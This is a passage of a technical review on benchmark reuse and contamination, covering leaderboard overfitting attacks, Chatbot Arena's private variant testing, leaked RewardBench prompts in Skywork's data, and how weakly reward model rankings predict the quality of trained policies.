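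Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) showed in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* that a different attack defeats the Ladder on small test sets. The attack repeatedly adds one input variable to the model with the best leaderboard score so far. They simulated 120 samples, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final test, with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds, the squared error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, although the model's expected error on new data was close to 1. They propose publishing the average score over resampled versions of the test set instead of the actual score, which makes small gains harder to detect.

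Showing only exact ranks doesn't solve the problem either. Zheng describes a contestant with two accounts who copies the leading account's answers to the other, changes one answer and checks whether that account moves ahead. Repeating this for every item reveals all the labels.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, can answer a wider range of questions than "what is the best score so far?". The analyst has a training set, and the organiser keeps a separate holdout set. When a result is nearly the same on both, the organiser returns the training-set value, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. When the two differ by more than a threshold, the organiser returns the holdout value with random noise added, and limits how many times this can happen. The noise hides the small coincidences that the boosting attack exploits. Like the Ladder, this method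 works only if the organiser controls all access to the test data.

### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

Reuse has inflated scores on real test sets much less than the worst case would suggest. Researchers had tuned models against the image classification benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and their new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises these results and attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. If reuse had been the main cause, we would expect the most heavily tuned models to fall furthest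 and drop in the ranking.

Kaggle competitions offer another check because their final rankings use labels that the public leaderboard never uses. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt examined one competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions. The top 50 entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 public items than on the 8,400 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, but the difference could have been due to chance.

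One explanation, from Mania and colleagues (2019), is that the models resemble one another. If most of them get the same images right and wrong, a thousand submissions provide far fewer independent chances to score well by luck than a thousand random lists do. This is the effect of ρ in the formula for the best of k. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers behave like the Ladder, mostly reacting to clear improvements over the previous best and ignoring small fluctuations.

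In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue that this second protection weakens when a benchmark reports several scores. One overall score leaves only one record to beat, but when there are several task scores and users weight them differently, many more submissions can be the best at something, and each reveals more about the test set. They prove that for a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for reliable best scores still grows only with log k. Once there are around log k tasks, the required size grows with √k, even with the best possible method of releasing scores.

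They also attacked four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Every submission except the last was a random rule for sending each prompt to one of two existing models, and the last was a majority vote of rules that had looked promising. In one version, the attacker saw only overall scores that set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final submission ranked first on the reused prompts but not on held-out ones in an average of 49% of trials in the first version and 95% in the second. However, these attacks made between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and were designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar.

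### Tests with language models

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much ordinary tuning on the test set inflates scores, using two image benchmarks and three small language tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings and random starting weights. They picked one version by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two versions' test scores. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight models on each of the five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

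Choosing on the test set raised the score by 0.1–0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where the models were far apart and the settings mattered little. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the score by 1.3–2.8 points. In 35 of the 40 cases, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Tuning on the test set changed the ranking mainly when only some models were tuned that way, because a bias shared by every model raises all their scores. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two of the 40 overtook a rival, and both rivals were nearly equal to them. When one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 overtook a rival. The experiment tried settings at random, so its results cover selection among settings but not development in which each attempt builds on the last.

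Contamination, where a model has been trained on the test questions, also usually raises scores without changing rankings much. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested 47 public language models on the original questions of four benchmarks and on paraphrased versions. A model that had memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. But when Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, the most contaminated one fell 17 places on GSM8K after the switch to paraphrases. In their simulations, the ranking changed noticeably only when contamination raised the scores of half the models by about 16 percentage points.

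This correlation is good evidence about the broad order of models, but weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. The 47 models range from small early ones to much stronger ones, so the correlation stays high even when similar models swap places. They also come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Testing with paraphrased questions can also miss contamination. Models trained on the paraphrased questions passed the test, and only newly written questions revealed the contamination.

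Some recent models have much larger leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks. In each test, the model answers one question and is then left to continue writing. If it writes out another question from the same test set, complete with the reference answer, that question counts as leaked. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test.

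When every leaked question was counted as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the procedure catches only word-for-word copies, so it could miss other leaks.

Anyone who has the labels can deliberately train on them, without needing a boosting attack. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained small T5 models, an older type of language model, on public test sets. One of them beat the best model on the HELM Lite leaderboard on nine of ten tasks and scored zero on the tenth. On MMLU, it scored 93.8%, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

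### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also keep the number of attempts secret. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena. It found that some companies could test several unreleased models there and publish only the score of the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They saw none from academic laboratories.

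The Leaderboard Illusion tested the effect of selection by submitting the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper recommends that the site publish the score of every model tested, with no option to withdraw it, and limit how many private models a company can test at once, for example to three. It discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

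The site's operators dispute the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points for the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company may test as many models as the site has capacity for. It also criticises a simulation in the paper that shows much larger gains, arguing that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. (Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile.) *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that a benchmark is meant to find variants that are truly better.

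The operators' figure for the gain from luck is plausible. When two models are almost evenly matched, one Arena point changes the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points. A win rate over 3,000 votes has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Arena points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points by luck. The 17-point gap between the two copies isn't surprising either, because identical models with intervals of about ±21 points differ by 12 points on average.

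The objection about disclosure still stands, though. When a developer publishes only one of 27 scores, readers can't tell how much of it is luck, and even a small gain is unfair to rivals who submitted once. Yang and Chen calculated how large a lead must be to count as significant when a developer has tried several variants and reported the best. The threshold for 27 related variants is the same as for 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. They also audited 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard. All but three lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden selection, and one of those three would lose its support if the developer had tried at least three variants.

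LMArena's best argument is that its selection bias shrinks as new votes arrive. People keep voting after a model's release, and those votes played no part in choosing the model. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 should roughly halve the error. LMArena also said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

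### Which of these protections do reward model leaderboards have?

A fixed benchmark collects no new votes, so a reward model that was lucky on RewardBench 2 keeps its extra points until the prompts change, no matter how often people rerun the test.

RewardBench 2 is also small. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, about 27 times as many items, so its sampling errors are about a fifth as large at the same accuracy. Choosing the highest-scoring model therefore inflates scores less by chance on ImageNet. The gaps between neighbouring models on RewardBench 2 are often smaller than one standard error, whereas the order in Fregonara and colleagues' image tests held up partly because the models' scores were far apart.

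Publishing the labels removes the main safeguard in the Kaggle results. The Ladder and the reusable holdout don't work here because developers can run the benchmark on their own computers as often as they like and see the result on every prompt as well as the six domain scores. Public labels alone don't make overfitting inevitable, since CIFAR-10's test labels were public too. But researchers who used CIFAR-10 usually trained on its fixed training set. Developers of reward models collect preference data from many sources and start from language models trained on much of the web, so test prompts can accidentally end up in either the preference data or the language model's training data.

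Reward models are probably similar to one another too, because many share base models and training data, so their errors should be strongly correlated. If a developer picks the best of 10 to 100 equally good variants, correlations between 0.46 and 0.90 imply inflation of about 0.5 to 2.0 points. In the 2025 results, the models in 8th to 15th place were within 1.4 points of each other, so even inflation in the middle of the estimated range could move a model several places.

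Test reuse can distort the ranking as well as the scores, because developers probably don't all tune on the benchmark to the same extent. One team may train a single model and test it once, while another tests a hundred versions, and the leaderboard shows one score for each team but not the number of attempts. If every developer tuned to the same extent, the order would still be roughly right.

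## Have reward model benchmarks been overfitted?

Prompts from the first RewardBench leaked into the training data of reward models at the top of its leaderboard. The leak is well documented, but there is little sign that it raised the models' scores. When the developers removed most of the matching prompts and retrained the models, the scores rose slightly.

### How test prompts reached the Skywork data

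Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, built a preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs from public sources and trained two reward models on it. In October 2024, the models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. A third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given only the opening of a user's turn, made up the question, and then answered it. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected responses.

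While Liu and colleagues were writing their paper, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 Magpie Ultra prompts might overlap with the test. The team suspected that Llama had trained on those prompts. Some of the older test sets that RewardBench draws on contain questions from popular training datasets such as Alpaca. A model that has memorised a question may repeat it when generating new ones, so test questions may have entered Magpie Ultra without anyone copying them.

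Liu and colleagues ran the RewardBench team's overlap script on their own data and on two other popular datasets.

| Preference dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

The cleaning covered only Magpie Ultra. It removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the 445 that remained still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, about 15% of the test. Some training prompts must therefore match more than one test prompt, which suggests that the matches come from common phrases more than from copied questions. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless.

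The script looks for shared n-grams, here runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words, so it misses reworded questions. For example, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) rewords "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" as "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", which shares no two consecutive words with the original. The script also misses prompts shorter than seven words, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" from RewardBench 2. It compares only prompts, so it can't detect leaked responses, and it can't check the data used to train the base model before reward model training.

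### Why the cleaned data gave higher scores

After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller Skywork model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing all matching pairs, from every source, gave almost identical results. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had trained the models on preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. This is plausible because the leaked prompts came with new responses and with labels from ArmoRM rather than RewardBench, and ArmoRM scored only 76.8 on Chat-Hard, the category with the subtlest comparisons.

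The result makes a boost of several points unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points each come from a single retraining, so chance could account for some of them. The retraining also used early stopping on a validation set, which may have raised the scores by itself. Liu and colleagues built their smaller reward model on Llama 3.1 8B. If Llama 3.1 405B had memorised RewardBench prompts, the 8B model had probably seen them too, and cleaning the preference data doesn't undo that exposure.

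A leak in one dataset can spread to many models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or trained on very similar data. The paper's new series of models started from the cleaned 80K dataset and then drew on Preference 700K, which has the most matches in the table above. One of these models leads the 2025 results for RewardBench 2, but the leak probably doesn't explain its lead, because most RewardBench 2 prompts were previously unreleased and the team had already trained an early version of the model when the benchmark came out.

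### Scores above 95%

By mid-2025 the best scores on the first RewardBench were close to the ceiling. The main 8B model in the second Skywork series scored 96.4, and an experimental version trained on more data scored 97.8. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA consider the benchmark no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, which have little room left to improve without overfitting to it.

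A high score alone doesn't prove overfitting, since a good enough reward model should do very well on an easy test. A score is suspicious, though, if it is higher than a model that always judged correctly would get. If 4% of the labels were wrong, that model would score 96%, and a higher score would require agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

Even developers can't always tell whether a higher score reflects overfitting or a better reward model. After releasing their first models, the Skywork team filtered the training data again, using several language models, and added some pairs they had previously discarded. The larger model's score rose from 93.8 to 96.8. The team held the new version back for further testing and wrote that they didn't know whether overfitting explained the gain.

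### Rewriting the test items

Wu and colleagues looked for overfitting by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes are mild, such as paraphrases and typos. Others are meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program. The team tested ten leading reward models, three of them generative.

The most informative change was to the math items in RewardBench, where the correct answer always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original score came from recognising the format. The models may have learned this from ordinary math training data, where boxed answers are also common, rather than from RewardBench. In either case, the benchmark overstated their ability to judge math.

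The other results are harder to interpret. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. That is fewer than the roughly 24 losses expected by chance if all seven were equally good.

Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of open-ended conversations. Averaged over the changes to the test items, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% in the Chat category and from 86.6% to 65.9% in Reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the category. Nothing suggests that they tuned this model to RewardBench, so reward models seem to be brittle in general, and a large drop on rewritten items is weak evidence of overfitting to the benchmark.

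Brittleness can still make the ranking wrong. A second version of this model, trained to give paraphrases similar scores, did worse than the ordinary one on the original items in all four categories, so it would have ranked lower on RewardBench. It was more robust, though, doing better on the rewritten items in three of the four categories.

### Do old and new scores agree?

Malik and colleagues at Ai2 compared models' scores on both versions of RewardBench and found that the scores agree less for outside models than for Ai2's own. They take this as a sign of possible "metric capture" of the first version, meaning that outside developers may have worked towards that benchmark until a higher score on it no longer meant a generally better model.

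Their paper gives a correlation of 0.97 for 17 of Ai2's models. Three of these are deliberately bad models trained on reversed preferences, and their extreme scores raise the correlation. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.90. The 2025 Skywork paper lists both scores for eight outside reward models that predate its own series, and the correlation between them is 0.84.

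That difference can be explained without metric capture. The eight outside models are within about 6 points of each other on the old benchmark, while the 14 Ai2 models span 13, and correlations are usually lower when scores are closer together. The standard correction for a narrower range lowers the Ai2 models' correlation from 0.90 to about 0.72, which is below the outside models' 0.84. Models from one developer also tend to have higher correlations because they share a recipe. The eight models in the second Skywork series, which comes from outside Ai2, have a correlation of 0.97. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, however.

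Comparing models with similar scores on the first RewardBench gives more support to Ai2's suspicion. Three of Ai2's models scored between 88.6 and 89.3 on the first version and between 69.5 and 72.6 on the second. Three outside models scored between 89.0 and 90.4 on the first but only between 56.3 and 66.5 on the second. However, the outside models are older and start from different base models, which could also explain the gap.

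The Ai2 models below allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same base model, learning rate and number of epochs, and differ only in their preference data. Tulu is Ai2's own dataset, and the Skywork data is the 80K set or a version of it.

| Preference data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu, two runs | 78.8 and 78.7 | 60.0 and 58.9 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 |

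The Skywork data gives the best score on RewardBench, but the combined Skywork and Tulu data gives the best score on RewardBench 2. We would expect this reversal if the Skywork team had selected data that suited RewardBench. However, the Skywork data also beats the Tulu data by about 6 points on RewardBench 2, so a large part of its advantage is real. The reversal is larger than the differences between Ai2's reruns, but there are only two pairs of reruns. The cause may also be the change in subject matter, since Malik and colleagues found that Tulu data helps with factuality, which is a domain only in RewardBench 2.

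### Why a 20-point drop proves little

The drop of 20 or more points on RewardBench 2 overstates any overfitting, because harder prompts and the choice among four responses instead of two also lower the scores. If a reward model has a 93% chance of preferring the right response to any one wrong response, and the three comparisons are independent, it picks the right response out of four 0.93³ = 80% of the time. The new format alone could therefore lower its score by 13 points. In practice the comparisons are related, so the loss is smaller.

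Ai2's models provide a rough control, because Malik and colleagues tuned them for later uses or trained them as open-ended experiments. The 14 Ai2 models without reversed preferences scored an average of 19 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The eight outside models scored an average of 23 points lower, or 21 without InternLM2-20B, which dropped by 34. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to the harder test. On these figures, overfitting would add a few points at most, and the two groups also differ in their base models and starting scores.

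### Choosing which results to publish

The first RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 models by mid-2025, but developers can test many more models than they enter. In 2024, for example, Liu and colleagues reported RewardBench scores for at least 19 reward models that they had trained, and released four. They used eight of the 19 to compare loss functions. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, but four others scored between 93.3 and 93.7, so these results give little reason to prefer it.

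Developers can also take their headline scores from different models. The abstract of the HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, but none of the nine conventional reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on different combinations of their data achieved both scores. The RM-Bench score belongs to a model trained only on multilingual data, which got 69.4% on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench score belongs to one trained on the English data, which got 79.9% on RM-Bench. The nine models averaged 77.9% on RM-Bench and 70.5% on JudgeBench. The paper reports all nine results and explains which model is which. Some of the differences between the models are real. For example, the multilingual model is less biased toward long answers.

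RewardBench 2 tests the six generative models among its 21 leading models with two prompting methods and reports the better score for each. The other 15 models are scored once. This is reasonable, since a bad prompt would make a generative model look worse than it is, but picking the better score gives these models a small advantage.

Ai2's own entries are also the best of several runs across settings and seeds. The 8B entry, in 20th place, appears to be the better of two runs with identical settings. The other run would have ranked below the model in 21st place.

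### Tuning on part of the benchmark

A more open form of tuning uses some of the test prompts for development and reports results on the rest. *Beyond Rubrics* used 100 prompts from each of five RewardBench 2 domains for development. A language model used these prompts to write sets of judging instructions, called skills, and the researchers kept the skill that worked best on them. On the remaining prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 68.3% to 86.8%.

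The two sets of prompts don't overlap, so the judge couldn't simply have memorised the answers. But both sets were filtered and labelled by the same rules, so a skill can still reflect conventions specific to the benchmark. For example, the DeepSeek judge's score in Safety rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, and some of that gain may come from learning when Ai2's rubric calls for a refusal. That part of the gain is much more useful to someone who wants the same refusals than to someone with a different policy.

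Testing a skill in another domain helps to distinguish general ability from habits that only work where the skill was developed. With a smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, the skill developed for Factuality raised the Factuality score from 52.2% to 64.3%, while the skill developed for Focus lowered it to about 41%. But in Math, a skill developed on the reasoning items of the first RewardBench helped as much as one developed on RewardBench 2, so the judge probably gained a more general ability from the math skills.

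Tuning can also overfit the 100 development prompts. When the researchers refined a skill repeatedly, its accuracy on the remaining prompts went up and down instead of steadily improving. They attribute this partly to selection on such a small set. An untuned judge and one tuned on 500 development prompts from the same benchmark don't belong in the same ranking, even if neither has seen the final test prompts.

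### What a fresh matched test set would settle

The evidence shows that RewardBench prompts leaked into training data, that developers used test scores to choose what to publish, and that some high math scores depended on formatting. Leaks or tuning may also have changed the order of the top models, and the field as a whole may have overfitted the first RewardBench, but these are only suspicions.

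RewardBench 2 can't show whether reward models were overfitted to the original RewardBench, because it changed the domains, difficulty and format all at once. A matched test set would repeat the original procedure with new prompts, as researchers did for ImageNet, using the same kinds of sources, the same filters and labelling rules, and responses from the same language models. If all reward models then lost about the same number of points, the new prompts would just be harder. If models developed after the original test became public lost more than older ones, that would be good evidence that the test had leaked into training data or that developers had tuned their models to it. Including models whose developers had never used the benchmark would make the comparison stronger.

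Testing for overfitting with a new benchmark requires many prompts or many models. Suppose someone built a second RewardBench 2 of the same size and compared how much two models' scores dropped. If the models' results had a correlation of 0.5, one model's lead over the other would have a standard error of about 1.1 points on each benchmark, and the change in that lead would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. One model would have to drop about 4.4 points more than the other for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than most plausible estimates of score inflation. Comparing groups of models would help, though by less than their number suggests if the models make the same mistakes.

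A matched set would also miss any shortcut that the original procedure created. A new RewardBench built the same way would again put every correct math answer in a box, so a reward model that favors boxed answers would keep its high score. Finding such shortcuts requires rewritten items like the ones Wu and colleagues used, and an ordinary reward model for comparison.

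## Does a higher rank predict a better trained policy?

Higher-ranked reward models are usually better at picking the best of several finished responses, but rank is a much poorer predictor of how good a policy trained with PPO will be. In Ai2's PPO experiments, benchmark scores separated broken reward models from working ones, but among the working ones a higher score didn't lead to a better policy. The evidence is thin because each data point requires training and testing a separate policy.

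### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

PPE was the first reward model benchmark to come with a large test of this kind. Frick and colleagues chose nine popular, recent reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO.

The training data came from 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two tests of knowledge and math. The starting model answered every prompt 16 times, and each reward model scored all the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. All nine reward models used the same drawn ranks, so the training sets differed only because the reward models ordered the answers differently.

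Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models over six days in September 2024. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's own test, which measures how well it predicts earlier votes by Arena users.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes (%) | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval |
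|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
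| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine policies ended no better than the starting model. The best one gained 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the starting model. This gain closed three quarters of the gap to the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 1228. The choice of reward model therefore mattered, but the reward models' sizes didn't help predict which would train the better policy. The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with InternLM2's 7B reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with its 20B model.

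RewardBench scores did not predict better policies either; across these nine reward models, they correlated negatively with policy quality. Two of the four reward models that failed to improve the policy, both from Skywork, rank 12th and 19th among the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2.

PPE predicted policy quality better. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* reports a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the policies' Arena results. Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor. Each reward model also ranked the 20 chatbots whose answers appear in the test, but how closely its ranking matched the users' ranking had almost no correlation with policy quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the chatbots better than any other reward model, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine on individual votes and was used to train one of the four failed policies. Frick, Li and colleagues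 suggest that accuracy may suit reward models meant for training, and rank correlation those meant for evaluating chatbots.

Even accuracy predicts policy quality only roughly. A baseline that always prefers the longer answer scores 59.8%, higher than three of the nine reward models. Yet training with one of those three, OffsetBias, produced the fourth-best policy.

### How firm is a correlation of 0.77?

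A correlation from nine reward models is very uncertain. The usual interval for a correlation r comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

With n models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95, so PPE's true predictive power could be anywhere from slight to excellent.

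The same formula gives the number of reward models an experiment needs to detect a correlation. With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and the true correlation has to be at least 0.82 for an 80% chance of a significant result. For the same chance, an experiment would need 29 reward models if the true correlation were 0.5, and 85 if it were 0.3.

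The interval also does not account for how many correlations Frick and colleagues examined. They compared five metrics on five tests of correctness and seven metrics in seven categories of human votes, 74 combinations in all. If all 74 were independent and none had any real relation to policy quality, the highest correlation would still be around 0.75. The combinations overlap heavily, so the real effect is smaller. If they were equivalent to ten independent combinations, the highest would be around 0.56. Frick and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.80 by using a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy, but this was one more measure, and they chose it after seeing the results.

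Accuracy is the measure that most people would have picked in advance, which counts in PPE's favour. The published tables give a correlation of 0.71 between overall accuracy on the human votes and the Arena scores, close to the headline figure. Most of that correlation comes from the two closely related Athene reward models, which have the highest accuracy and were used to train the two best policies. Among the other seven models, the correlation is 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. Four of the researchers behind PPE also helped to build Athene, though they couldn't have influenced the blind votes.

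RewardBench's negative correlation is no more reliable. Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already scored well on RewardBench, and a test is unlikely to predict much within a group it helped select. The group also included Skywork's models, whose training data contained leaked RewardBench prompts. The experiment is good evidence that a high RewardBench score didn't guarantee a useful reward model in 2024, but weak evidence that higher-scoring models were less useful.

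Each reward model was used to train only one policy, from one starting model with one algorithm. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model. In their DPO setup, each reward model scored a fixed batch of answers once, before training, which is closer to best-of-N selection than to PPO.

### Picking the best of 16 responses

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 separately for best-of-N and for PPO. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a relatively weak chat model from Ai2. The prompts came from seven existing tests of math, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. For each prompt, they took the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

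Fisher's interval for this correlation is 0.82 to 0.91. The true interval is somewhat wider because many of the 113 reward models share a base model and training data, but the relationship is clearly strong. Factuality had the highest correlation of any domain, and Math scores predicted results on math and coding tests especially well. Focus and Ties, which make up a third of the final score, were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues say this is because none of the seven tests directly measures those two skills.

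The choice of generator also matters. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because more of their 16 responses were correct. When most of the candidates are right, even a poor reward model usually picks a right one, so the results are weak evidence of its skill. A weak generator makes the experiment more sensitive, but it also means that the 0.87 was measured where selection had many errors to fix. A higher-ranked reward model is likely to help less when best-of-N is applied to a model that already does well on the task.

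The 113 reward models also have a wide range of scores, and correlations fall when the range is narrower. If the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of the original, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation becomes

ur/√(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.87 and u = 1/3, the correlation is 0.51. For best-of-N sampling, RewardBench 2 therefore predicts well whether a reward model belongs in the upper or lower half of the table, but it predicts the order of the top models much less precisely.

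### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train 17 policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT, each with a different reward model but the same prompts. They tried several settings for each policy and kept the best checkpoint. The results below are averages over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of it trained with DPO on Ai2's Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Score of the trained policy |
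|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and its prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model or different prompts | 5 | 65.6–72.9 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark scores of the nine matched reward models span 18.9 points, but the scores of their policies span only 1.2. The lowest-scoring reward model (49.8) trained a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one (68.7) trained a policy that scored 59.8. Two of the nine had the same base model, data and settings, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so most of the 1.2-point range could be ordinary variation between runs. Malik and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues also found that reward models with different accuracies gave similar results in PPO.

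The benchmark score was informative for the three deliberately bad reward models in the second row. The worst of them scored 6.1%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, and its policy scored 16 points below the starting model.

### Reward models from a different lineage

Of the five mismatched reward models, three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and the other two were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. The five include the three highest-scoring models of all 17 on the benchmark, but none of the policies trained with them reached 59.

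Some of the 17 reward models allow a close comparison, because they share a learning rate and trained for one epoch.

| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 and 71.9 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 60.0 and 59.1 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
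| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

With the combined data, changing the base model from Tulu to Llama raised the benchmark score by 4 to 5 points and the best-of-16 result by about 2, but lowered the PPO result by 5 to 6 points. The reward model that scored 72.9 improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A reversed-preference model that scored 21.9 did almost as well, improving the policy by 0.1 points.

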